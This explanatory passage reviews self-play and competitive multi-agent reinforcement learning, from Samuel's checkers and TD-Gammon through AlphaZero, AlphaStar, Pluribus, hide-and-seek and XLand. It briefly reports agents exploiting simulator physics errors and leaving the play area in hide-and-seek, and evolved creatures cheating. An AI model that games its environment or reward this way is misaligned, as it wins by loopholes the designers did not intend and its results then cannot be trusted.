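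Weighting training toward hard opponents also changes the learner's goal. Fictitious self-play rewards a good average result, so a learner can ignore a rare opponent that always beats it. Concentrating on the hardest opponents makes the learner improve its worst result, which is closer to reducing its exploitability. The method is still in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents it as the remedy for wasted games when training drones to intercept other drones.

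### Solving for the opponent

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, calculate the mix of opponents from the results between stored policies. The program

1. plays the stored policies against each other and records the payoffs in a table;
2. solves the table as a small game, usually for its Nash equilibrium;
3. trains a new policy, by reinforcement learning, as an approximate best response to that equilibrium mixture;
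4. adds the new policy to the store and repeats.

The method extends an older algorithm, double oracle, which uses exact best responses and in theory reaches the equilibrium of any two-player game that can be written as a finite table. In the derby, it needs only three policies. It starts with Charger and adds Dodger, the best response to Charger. The equilibrium between those two is to play Dodger every time, so it then adds Lurker, the best response to Dodger. With all three styles in the table, the equilibrium is the 29–43–29 mixture, which no style can beat.

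The number of pairings in the table grows with the square of the number of policies, so 900 stored policies produce about 400,000 pairings. PSRO can also stop too early. Once the stored policies can be mixed into an equilibrium, no new policy has a positive payoff against that mixture, even if the game still contains strategies worth learning.

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose a variant, rectified Nash response, in which each policy with a share in the equilibrium trains only against the policies it beats or ties with. In a cyclic game, training against the policies that beat it would make the population less varied. For instance, a Charger that trains against Dodgers becomes more like a Lurker, while one that trains against Lurkers becomes a better Charger.

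They tested the variant, rectified Nash response, on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas. The higher bid wins each area, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. With the same number of training runs, rectified Nash response produced a stronger population than PSRO with an ordinary Nash mixture or a uniform one, and naive self-play came last. However, when they counted every agent naive self-play had produced, instead of just the final one, it slightly outperformed both of those versions of PSRO. Much of naive self-play's weakness in Blotto therefore seems to come from discarding old agents.

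### Real games as spinning tops

Naive self-play has done well in chess and Go, though it would hardly ever work if every game were as cyclic as the derby. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They arrange a game's strategies by height, with stronger strategies higher up, and the width at each height shows how many strategies beat each other in cycles there. They argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. These games have few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody, but many ways to be mediocre, so the cycles are mostly in the middle.

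"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that there can be enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill. Suppose that players can exchange n bits of information through their moves while either side can still win. One can then design strategies that announce an identity number, read the opponent's number, look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Since the table can hold any pattern of results, the game must contain a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, while Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. People would hardly ever play such odd strategies, and the proof doesn't show that cycles become rarer near the top.

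Czarnecki and colleagues tested for this shape by generating about 1,000 agents for each of several small games. They varied how far ahead a search program looked and included some agents that tried to lose. They then sorted the agents into layers, with the agents that make up the equilibrium at the top, those in the equilibrium among the remaining agents next, and so on. The layers were widest in the middle for the real games they tested, including Go on a 3 by 3 board and StarCraft II, for which they used agents from a learning system. Blotto did not fit, because stronger play there requires mixing more and more strategies. The small boards and artificial agents limit what these results show about expert play, but *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in data from real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

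The shape affects how many opponents a learner needs. In simulated training on these games, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with one that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, but above a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the strongest agents in almost every case. A learner that starts higher up, for example by imitating experts, needs fewer opponents because the shape is narrower there.

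### Forgetting and disengagement

Self-play can also go backwards because of forgetting, even when the game is not non-transitive. A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of numbers, so training against new opponents can overwrite what it learned about old ones. A policy may start losing to a predecessor that it used to beat, even when a single policy could have beaten both the old and new opponents. Training against stored opponents helps with forgetting as well as with cycles because the policy keeps practising its old skills.

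Learning can also stop because one side is too strong, which researchers call disengagement. Under the Elo model, if the learner wins with probability p, a small improvement in its skill raises its win rate by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The variance of a win-or-lose reward is also proportional to p(1 − p). The training signal is therefore about 25 times weaker when the learner wins 99% of its games than in an even match.

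A current copy of the learner is always an even match, but many stored past versions will be far weaker. Training against them to prevent forgetting therefore makes disengagement, in which games are too one-sided to teach the learner much, more likely. A good training scheme needs old opponents so that the learner doesn't forget how to beat them, along with well-matched opponents so that it keeps improving.

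### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, is the best-documented attempt to provide both. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and it is rewarded for the result only at the end of the match, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

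Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the agents for straying from this imitation policy and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following the build order of a human game. They did this because trial and error can steer an agent away from a strategy that might eventually be better. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them.

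The league had twelve learning agents, in three roles:

- **Three main agents**, one for each race, were the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players in the league by prioritised fictitious self-play, and 15% against past exploiters and past main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Three main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise against older versions of the main agents, which kept it from disengaging.
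- **Six league exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They trained against all past players, and the main exploiters did not target them.

Periodically, the program froze a copy of each learning agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. It added an exploiter early if the exploiter beat all its targets in more than 70% of games. It then reset main exploiters to the imitation policy, and did the same to league exploiters with a probability of 25%, so that they would look for new strategies. Exploiters were meant to expose flaws that the main agents could then correct, so they did not have to be good all-round players. Training lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each learning agent, and produced almost 900 players.

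Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a simpler setting, with one map, only Protoss players and less training. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0. Naive self-play scored 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious self-play and 1,273 for the prioritised version. But agents trained by naive self-play tended to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other two methods. An even mix of naive and prioritised self-play was best on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71%. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

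Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without any scored 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An agent trained only by imitation scored 936, and one that made full use of human data reached 1,540. Competition improved on what the agent learned from people, but within this training budget it was not enough for the agent to learn StarCraft from scratch. More training might have narrowed the gap.

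The league seems to have avoided going in circles. At each stage of training, the equilibrium among all its players put most of its weight on recent ones, which would not happen if old strategies kept coming back. Among the Protoss players, about 3 million rock-paper-scissors triples included an exploiter, while only about 200 contained only main agents. More of the possible triples include an exploiter, but that could hardly account for such a large difference.

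DeepMind then entered the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see. In the final test, the Protoss agent won 25 of 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of 30. All three were rated Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation policy alone had ranked above 84% of players.

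These results show that AlphaStar was very strong against opponents who did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly, and later attacks on Go programs showed that even superhuman agents can have exploitable weaknesses. Other developers have since used leagues to train racing drones.

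### Old or new opponents: a wind-farm test

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two wind turbines in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. Training against only the latest rival produced a more robust agent than training against all past rivals, the opposite of what the theory so far suggests. A controller turned the turbines slightly away from the wind so that the front one's wake would miss the one behind it. An adversary falsified the sensor readings, within set limits, to reduce the power output. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, so the game was zero-sum, but the two sides had different roles and neither trained against copies of itself.

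Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training. In the "Arms Race", each controller trained only against the latest adversary. In "Synthetic Self Play", it trained against adversaries chosen at random, with equal probability, from all earlier ones, as well as against ordinary sensor noise. In "Self-Play", the controller and adversary learned at the same time. They then tested the best controller from each method against the strongest adversaries.

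Even in its worst case, the Arms Race controller produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply faced the wind, while a controller trained only on random noise lost 39% in its worst case. Simultaneous training appeared to settle with the adversary dominating the controller, which looks like disengagement.

The Arms Race may have succeeded partly because every round of training lasted 250,000 steps, so a controller that had to share those steps among many old adversaries got little practice against each one. But the Arms Race's sixth controller could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and its ninth could no longer work with accurate sensors. The winner was the seventh, which Quick and colleagues chose because it had the best average result against the Arms Race's own adversaries. The final test included one of those adversaries, so the 7.9% may be optimistic.

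They also warn that results varied a great deal between training runs and would almost certainly change with different random starting values. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training against the latest rival works best. It is better evidence for keeping old policies, because a developer who kept only the last Arms Race controller would have had one that could not handle accurate sensors.

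## What has self-play achieved in board and video games?

In 1959, the best-known self-play program played checkers at the level of a decent amateur. By 2019, self-play programs had beaten a world-champion chess program, the world champions at Dota 2 and leading professionals at six-player poker. Over those years, the designers of board-game programs built in less and less knowledge of how to play, although the designers of video-game programs partly reversed this trend.

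### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, chose checkers because its simple rules let him concentrate on machine learning. The program he describes in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece count, and the program chose 16 of them to use at a time and learned their weights.

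The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from its next position, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. If Alpha won the game, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After three defeats, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a drastic change that could free it from a dead end.

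In a first series of 28 games, the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". He concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of playing time, to beat its programmer. But learning was erratic, and after 28 games the program still could not win an endgame with two kings against one. Samuel's 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports much better play, though still not good enough to beat masters.

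Self-play made Samuel's checkers program better at whatever its scoring rule favoured. Samuel himself fixed the value the rule gave to having more pieces. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

### TD-Gammon and the dice

The next major success came in backgammon, where players roll dice and race their pieces around a board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win or a double-value win. For every roll, the program scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best result for the side to play. It started with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

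The program learned by temporal differences, which means that it corrected each estimate towards the one that followed it:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

In this formula, w stands for the network's weights, Yₜ for its estimate at move t, and α for the size of the correction. The gradient ∇Yₖ is the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. λ controls how far back the correction reaches. With λ at 0.7, an estimate made three moves earlier gets about 34% of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

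After 200,000 games against itself, a network given only the raw board as input roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the new network, which made it far stronger than any previous program. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. Version 2.1, which had played about 1.5 million games against itself and used a short look-ahead search, lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Such short matches involve a lot of luck, but experts who analysed its moves also rated it close to the best humans.

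TD-Gammon changed how people played backgammon. For thirty years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to a spot where the opponent might hit it. The program chose a different move, some top players tried it in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared.

Tesauro gives several reasons why self-play worked so well in backgammon. Dice bring the learner into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores more of the game. In a game without chance, a program can settle on a terrible strategy that works against a copy of itself because both sides keep to the same narrow set of positions. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Dice and mostly forward movement also ensure that even random play eventually ends and produces a winner to learn from. Small changes to a backgammon position usually make small changes to the chance of winning,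 so a network can learn to estimate that chance more easily.

Simple rules of thumb also work well in backgammon. The network first learned that exposed pieces are bad and blocking points are good, which was enough to beat typical human beginners. In Go, by contrast, a stone's value depends much more on the stones around it. These explanations are plausible, but Tesauro reports no experiment that separates their effects. He suggested that programs for chess and Go would need a source of randomness other than dice, such as sampling moves from a probability distribution.

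### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo programs learned partly from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that one version defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and another beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. After playing about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

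DeepMind next removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its neural network takes a position and returns **p**, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Training repeats this loop:

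1. From the current position, the program simulates 800 lines of play. At each step of a line, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + kP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and k is a constant. The formula favours moves that look good and moves that the search has hardly tried.
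2. Each line stops at a new position, which the network evaluates, or at the end of the game, which the rules score. The program uses that value to update the averages along the line.
3. The program turns the number of times it tried each move into probabilities **π**, draws its actual move from them, and repeats the search for the other side. The finished game gives a result z of 1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖², and the program plays its next games with the updated network.

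The first term of l penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds a flaw in the first move and, over 800 visits, visits them 200, 560 and 40 times. The target **π** is then 25%, 70% and 5%. The second term is 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the target exactly. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

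Although the search relies on the network's judgement, it can improve on it by using the exact rules to work out where each move leads. Training then teaches the network to reach the same conclusion without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. Training also uses the results of finished games to correct the network's forecasts of who will win.

Silver and colleagues report the following training runs and matches. None of the opponents was human.

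| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. Generating the games for those four hours on a single chip would have taken more than two years.

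AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. However, an earlier match gave the programs a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under tournament time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

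The designers still gave AlphaZero the rules, a way of encoding the board and moves, a limit on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to scale random noise added to the search. This noise, and the drawing of moves at random from the search probabilities π, provided the variety that dice had provided in backgammon, much as Tesauro had suggested.

AlphaZero also always trained against its latest network. AlphaGo Zero had kept its best player as the opponent until a new one beat it by a set margin, similar to how Samuel used Alpha and Beta. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without this safeguard, so naive self-play can work very well in Go.

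### Dota 2 and poker

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight in real time and see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two tests against people. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019, and won more than 99% of its games in a public trial called OpenAI Arena.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months and, by OpenAI's count, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. It learned without recordings of human games, whereas AlphaStar started by imitating them. But its designers limited the game to 17 of more than 100 heroes, wrote scripts to handle tasks such as buying items, and gave rewards for intermediate gains as well as for winning. They also kept changing the network and the game during training, and transferred what the old network had learned to the new one instead of starting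 again.

In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs as they gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Their own program, Pluribus, had no such guarantee either, since it played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Pluribus started from random play and learned by counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much better or worse one player would have done with each alternative action at each decision. It adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In the usual version, probabilities are proportional to positive regrets, so if calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding 0, the player calls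 75% of the time and raises 25%.

Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. It used no records of human play, but its designers had simplified poker by grouping similar hands and considering only a few bet sizes.

The poker program Pluribus had to search ahead without seeing its opponents' cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player secretly chooses first. If that player assumes the opponent will play all three moves equally often, every choice has the same value, so the player could settle on always playing rock and lose to an opponent who responds by always playing paper. Pluribus therefore assumed that each player might switch among four strategies later in the hand. It also worked out how it would play with any cards it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal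 the ones it had.

Thirteen professional poker players, each with more than $1 million in winnings, took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of the program Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, after a statistical correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the evidence that it was ahead is good but not overwhelming. Over another 10,000 hands in total, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

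### Why games suit self-play

Samuel wanted an activity with definite, known rules and a clear goal, and said that many economically important problems lack such rules. When the rules are known exactly, a computer can simulate the activity without error. AlphaZero depends on this exact simulation both in training and when it searches for a move.

Games are also easy to simulate. Tesauro points out that a program can generate almost unlimited games of backgammon, while one that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of past data. Physical robots also learn slowly because they have to move and can break. A game can restart immediately, and its rules determine the winner without a human judge.

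Self-play also works better when a zero-sum game has only two sides, because neither gains by cooperating. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances, and self-play alone can produce conventions that human partners do not share. Meta's Cicero (2022) therefore combined self-play with data from human games. Pure self-play continued to succeed in two-player games. DeepMind's DeepNash, also from 2022, learned Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and won 84% of its games against expert humans online. By January 2026, Sakana AI had used a language model to write the competing programs in a Core War experiment.

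### General algorithms, specialised networks

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, since Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the scale of the exploration noise, and the same basic network design for each game.

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, and its chess network could not take a Go position as input. The chess network takes an 8 by 8 board described by 119 layers of numbers and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes a 19 by 19 board described by 17 layers and chooses among 362.

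Later algorithms applied similar methods to more games. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) played chess, shogi, Go and Atari video games, looking ahead with a model it had learned of each game instead of the rules. Student of Games (2023) played chess and Go along with two games of hidden information, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard, though it was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. Both algorithms still trained separately for each game.

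The AlphaZero experiments show that one learning method can master several games, but they do not test whether skill at one game helps with another. A chess player who takes up shogi already knows about checkmate and sacrificing a piece for an attack, whereas AlphaZero's shogi network started from random weights, so it could not build on chess training.

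## Does competition produce new skills, and do they carry over to other tasks?

Experiments with simulated bodies can test whether skill at one game helps with another task, which AlphaZero's matches can't. In a world with gravity, friction and loose objects, a competing agent has to push, block, climb or keep its balance, and those skills seem useful for more than beating a rival. In some of these experiments, the researchers removed the rival and gave the agent a different task.

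### Creatures that fought over a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genotype described both its body and the network that moved its joints, so the two evolved together. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

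f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

A creature that finished one unit away while its rival was three units away scored 1.5, and the rival scored 0.5. A creature could raise its score by keeping its rival away as well as by getting close.

In most runs two populations evolved side by side, and each creature fought the best member of the other population from the previous generation. Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube, and others simply fell on it. Once both sides could reach it, creatures evolved counter-strategies such as shoving their rivals aside, covering the cube with their bodies, or batting it away with one arm and catching it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times, while in others one population found a good method early and the second never managed to counter it.

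Competition produced a variety of tactics across the populations, but most of the creatures did the same thing whatever their rival did, and only a few could follow the cube when it moved. Sims suspected that creatures facing many different species would have needed to be more adaptable.

Sims later matched the best creatures from separate runs against each other, which tested them on new opponents in the same game. Creatures could also evolve inventive bodies without a rival. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also shows creatures selected for swimming, walking, jumping and following, along with outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

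Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how other researchers have since repeated and extended this work on ordinary PCs. *CompetEvo* (2024) revisited the idea using a race and a form of sumo wrestling. Agents whose bodies could evolve grew sturdier limbs and had a clear advantage over the original design. Some racers grew large front legs and used their inertia to throw themselves forward.

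### Wrestlers in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) kept the agents' bodies fixed and trained the policies by reinforcement learning. The agents, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", played four games: a race to opposite ends of an arena, a game in which one agent blocks another's path, sumo, and a penalty shoot-out. A win was generally worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000.

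An untrained humanoid falls over at once, so it almost never wins by luck and has nothing to learn from. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents therefore also earned a reward for basics such as standing and moving forward. The reward at step t was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the reward for basics, R is the result of the match (which counts only at the last step), and αₜ falls steadily to zero.

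The agents learned several moves that were not specified in the reward. Blockers raised their arms and runners ducked underneath. One sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right to fool the defender. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the extra reward for basic movement skills throughout training. These agents lost clearly to the first group, and their wrestlers learned only to stand up and move towards the centre of the ring. The fighting moves therefore came from competition and not from the extra reward.

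The researchers also found that competition could produce narrow skills. After long training, agents did well against the opponents they had trained with but not against opponents from other training runs. Kickers that always started with the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there, so the researchers had to vary its position, a little at first and then more.

To test whether sumo skills were useful elsewhere, Bansal and colleagues removed the opponent and subjected a humanoid wrestler to gusts of wind, which it had not faced in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. They ran 200 episodes of at most 500 steps and counted the steps before each agent fell.

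| Force of each gust | Sumo wrestler (steps) | Walker (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted longer than the walker at every force, although its results varied a lot between episodes. This is real transfer to a task without an opponent, but the task is close to sumo, which depends mostly on staying upright when shoved. The walker is also a poor comparison, because it had learned to move forward, which is less stable than standing, and nothing in its training had pushed it. The wind test shows that sumo teaches balance, but not that learning balance requires an opponent. A humanoid that had practised standing alone while random forces hit it might have done as well as the wrestler, or better.

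### Six stages of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced a longer chain of skills. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated area containing walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each hider earned 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching boxes. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything.

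*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers follow | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb a ramp and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
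| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground. A seeker used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grabbed the box, and moved it while standing on top. The agents also found other loopholes. Some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes, and others exploited errors in the simulated physics. Competition selected for these loopholes as well as for ramp use because both helped agents win.

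The agents' progress depended heavily on their environment. When the researchers kept the random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape. When they removed the walls, agents reached only four stages in the full game and two in the one-against-one game. The competition was the same in each case, but in a plain room it soon stopped producing new skills, much as Clune argued about self-play in a fixed world.

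The researchers also compared competition with count-based exploration, a simple form of artificial curiosity in which an agent earns a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state it has visited N times. The hundredth visit therefore earns a tenth as much as the first. Agents trained this way moved boxes a good deal when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it covered everything the agent could observe, because there were too many trivially new states to visit. Competing agents did not need a person to choose which kinds of novelty to reward.

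### What the hiders and seekers could do afterwards

The transfer test had five single-agent tasks with the same controls, observations and types of object as hide-and-seek. The researchers compared how three groups of agents learned these tasks: agents that had already trained on hide-and-seek, agents pretrained by curiosity, and agents that started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek |
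|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes lock, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
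| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from scratch, and slightly slower learning |

The most surprising result came from Shelter Construction, in which agents build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had no advantage at this task, even after hundreds of millions of episodes in a game that rewarded good shelters. The researchers conjecture that hide-and-seek gave the agents useful ways of representing rooms and objects, which helped on three tasks, but that their skills were too entangled with the game to reuse.

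Tests of agents from each stage give limited evidence that skills carry over to other tasks. On Lock and Return, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so memory and navigation improved as competition continued. On Object Counting, first-stage agents did best, and agents lost the ability in later training. On the two building tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had gone through the fort, ramp and surfing stages. If those later stages had taught a general skill with objects, the agents that went through them should have done better on the building tasks.

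### XLand: many games instead of one

An agent that has played only one game may have no reason to keep its skills separate from that game. DeepMind's XLand changed the game itself, as Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, explain. A task in XLand has three parts:

- a world, which a program builds from blocks of terrain, movable objects and starting positions;
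- a game, which gives each player a goal;
- the policies of the other players, if there are any.

Goals use "and", "or" and "not" to combine simple relations, such as being near something, being on it, holding it or seeing it. For example, a goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or to see the opponent. Two-player hide-and-seek needs only one relation, because the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is not to be seen. An agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is true, up to 900 in an episode of two simulated minutes. It sees its own goal but not the goals of others. Games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, with many in between.

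Most random tasks would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the program filtered them. It ran ten trial episodes of each proposed task with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did not do well. For example, one setting would reject a task if the agent scored more than 450 in any of its ten trials. The thresholds changed during training, since a task that is too hard for the agent early on may suit it later.

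DeepMind trained five generations of agents in this way. Each new generation first learned to imitate the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of other players. The first two generations used "self reward-play", in which an agent that had achieved a goal was rewarded for undoing it and then for achieving it again. This encouraged agents to change things in the world, whereas an agent under the ordinary reward might avoid touching anything because doing so could lose it points.

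The final agent faced 11,746 test tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of world and game, each paired with seven other players. Stooke and colleagues divided its score on each game by a reference score from the best mixture of known agents. The agent reached at least 82% of the reference on about nine-tenths of the games, and its median was 112%. It earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, including every task that people could solve, though a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count.

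Results on a separate set of 42 handwritten tasks, which were kept out of training, are easier to interpret. The tasks included hide-and-seek, capture the flag, King of the Hill, and physical problems such as keeping a ball off a red floor without holding it. The agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible score. Stooke and colleagues report good performance on hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag, although none of the 700,000 games in the agent's training was capture the flag. The agent seemed to rely on rules of thumb. When it had not learned how to reach a goal, it moved things around until it happened to reach a rewarding state. It also tended to tag any player holding an object mentioned in its goal, whatever that player was trying to do.

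After 100 million steps of further training on a new task, or about half an hour, the XLand agent's scores rose sharply, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. This looks like much stronger transfer than in hide-and-seek, though the XLand agent had already practised a huge number of similar games.

### Competition or variety?

XLand contained both rivals and varied tasks, so its headline results don't show how much each contributed. As training progressed, the filter that selected tasks chose stronger opponents and more competitive games, although it wasn't explicitly programmed to. Rivals therefore seem to have been a useful source of hard tasks once the agents had mastered easier ones, but the agents also kept encountering new worlds and goals.

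Stooke and colleagues tested some parts of their training method by removing them. With the full method, early agents scored above zero on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Performance fell substantially when either the task filter or self reward-play was removed, and agents trained without both learned nothing useful. Choosing suitable tasks was therefore essential, but agents in every run still trained with a varied pool of other players, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much the rivals contributed.

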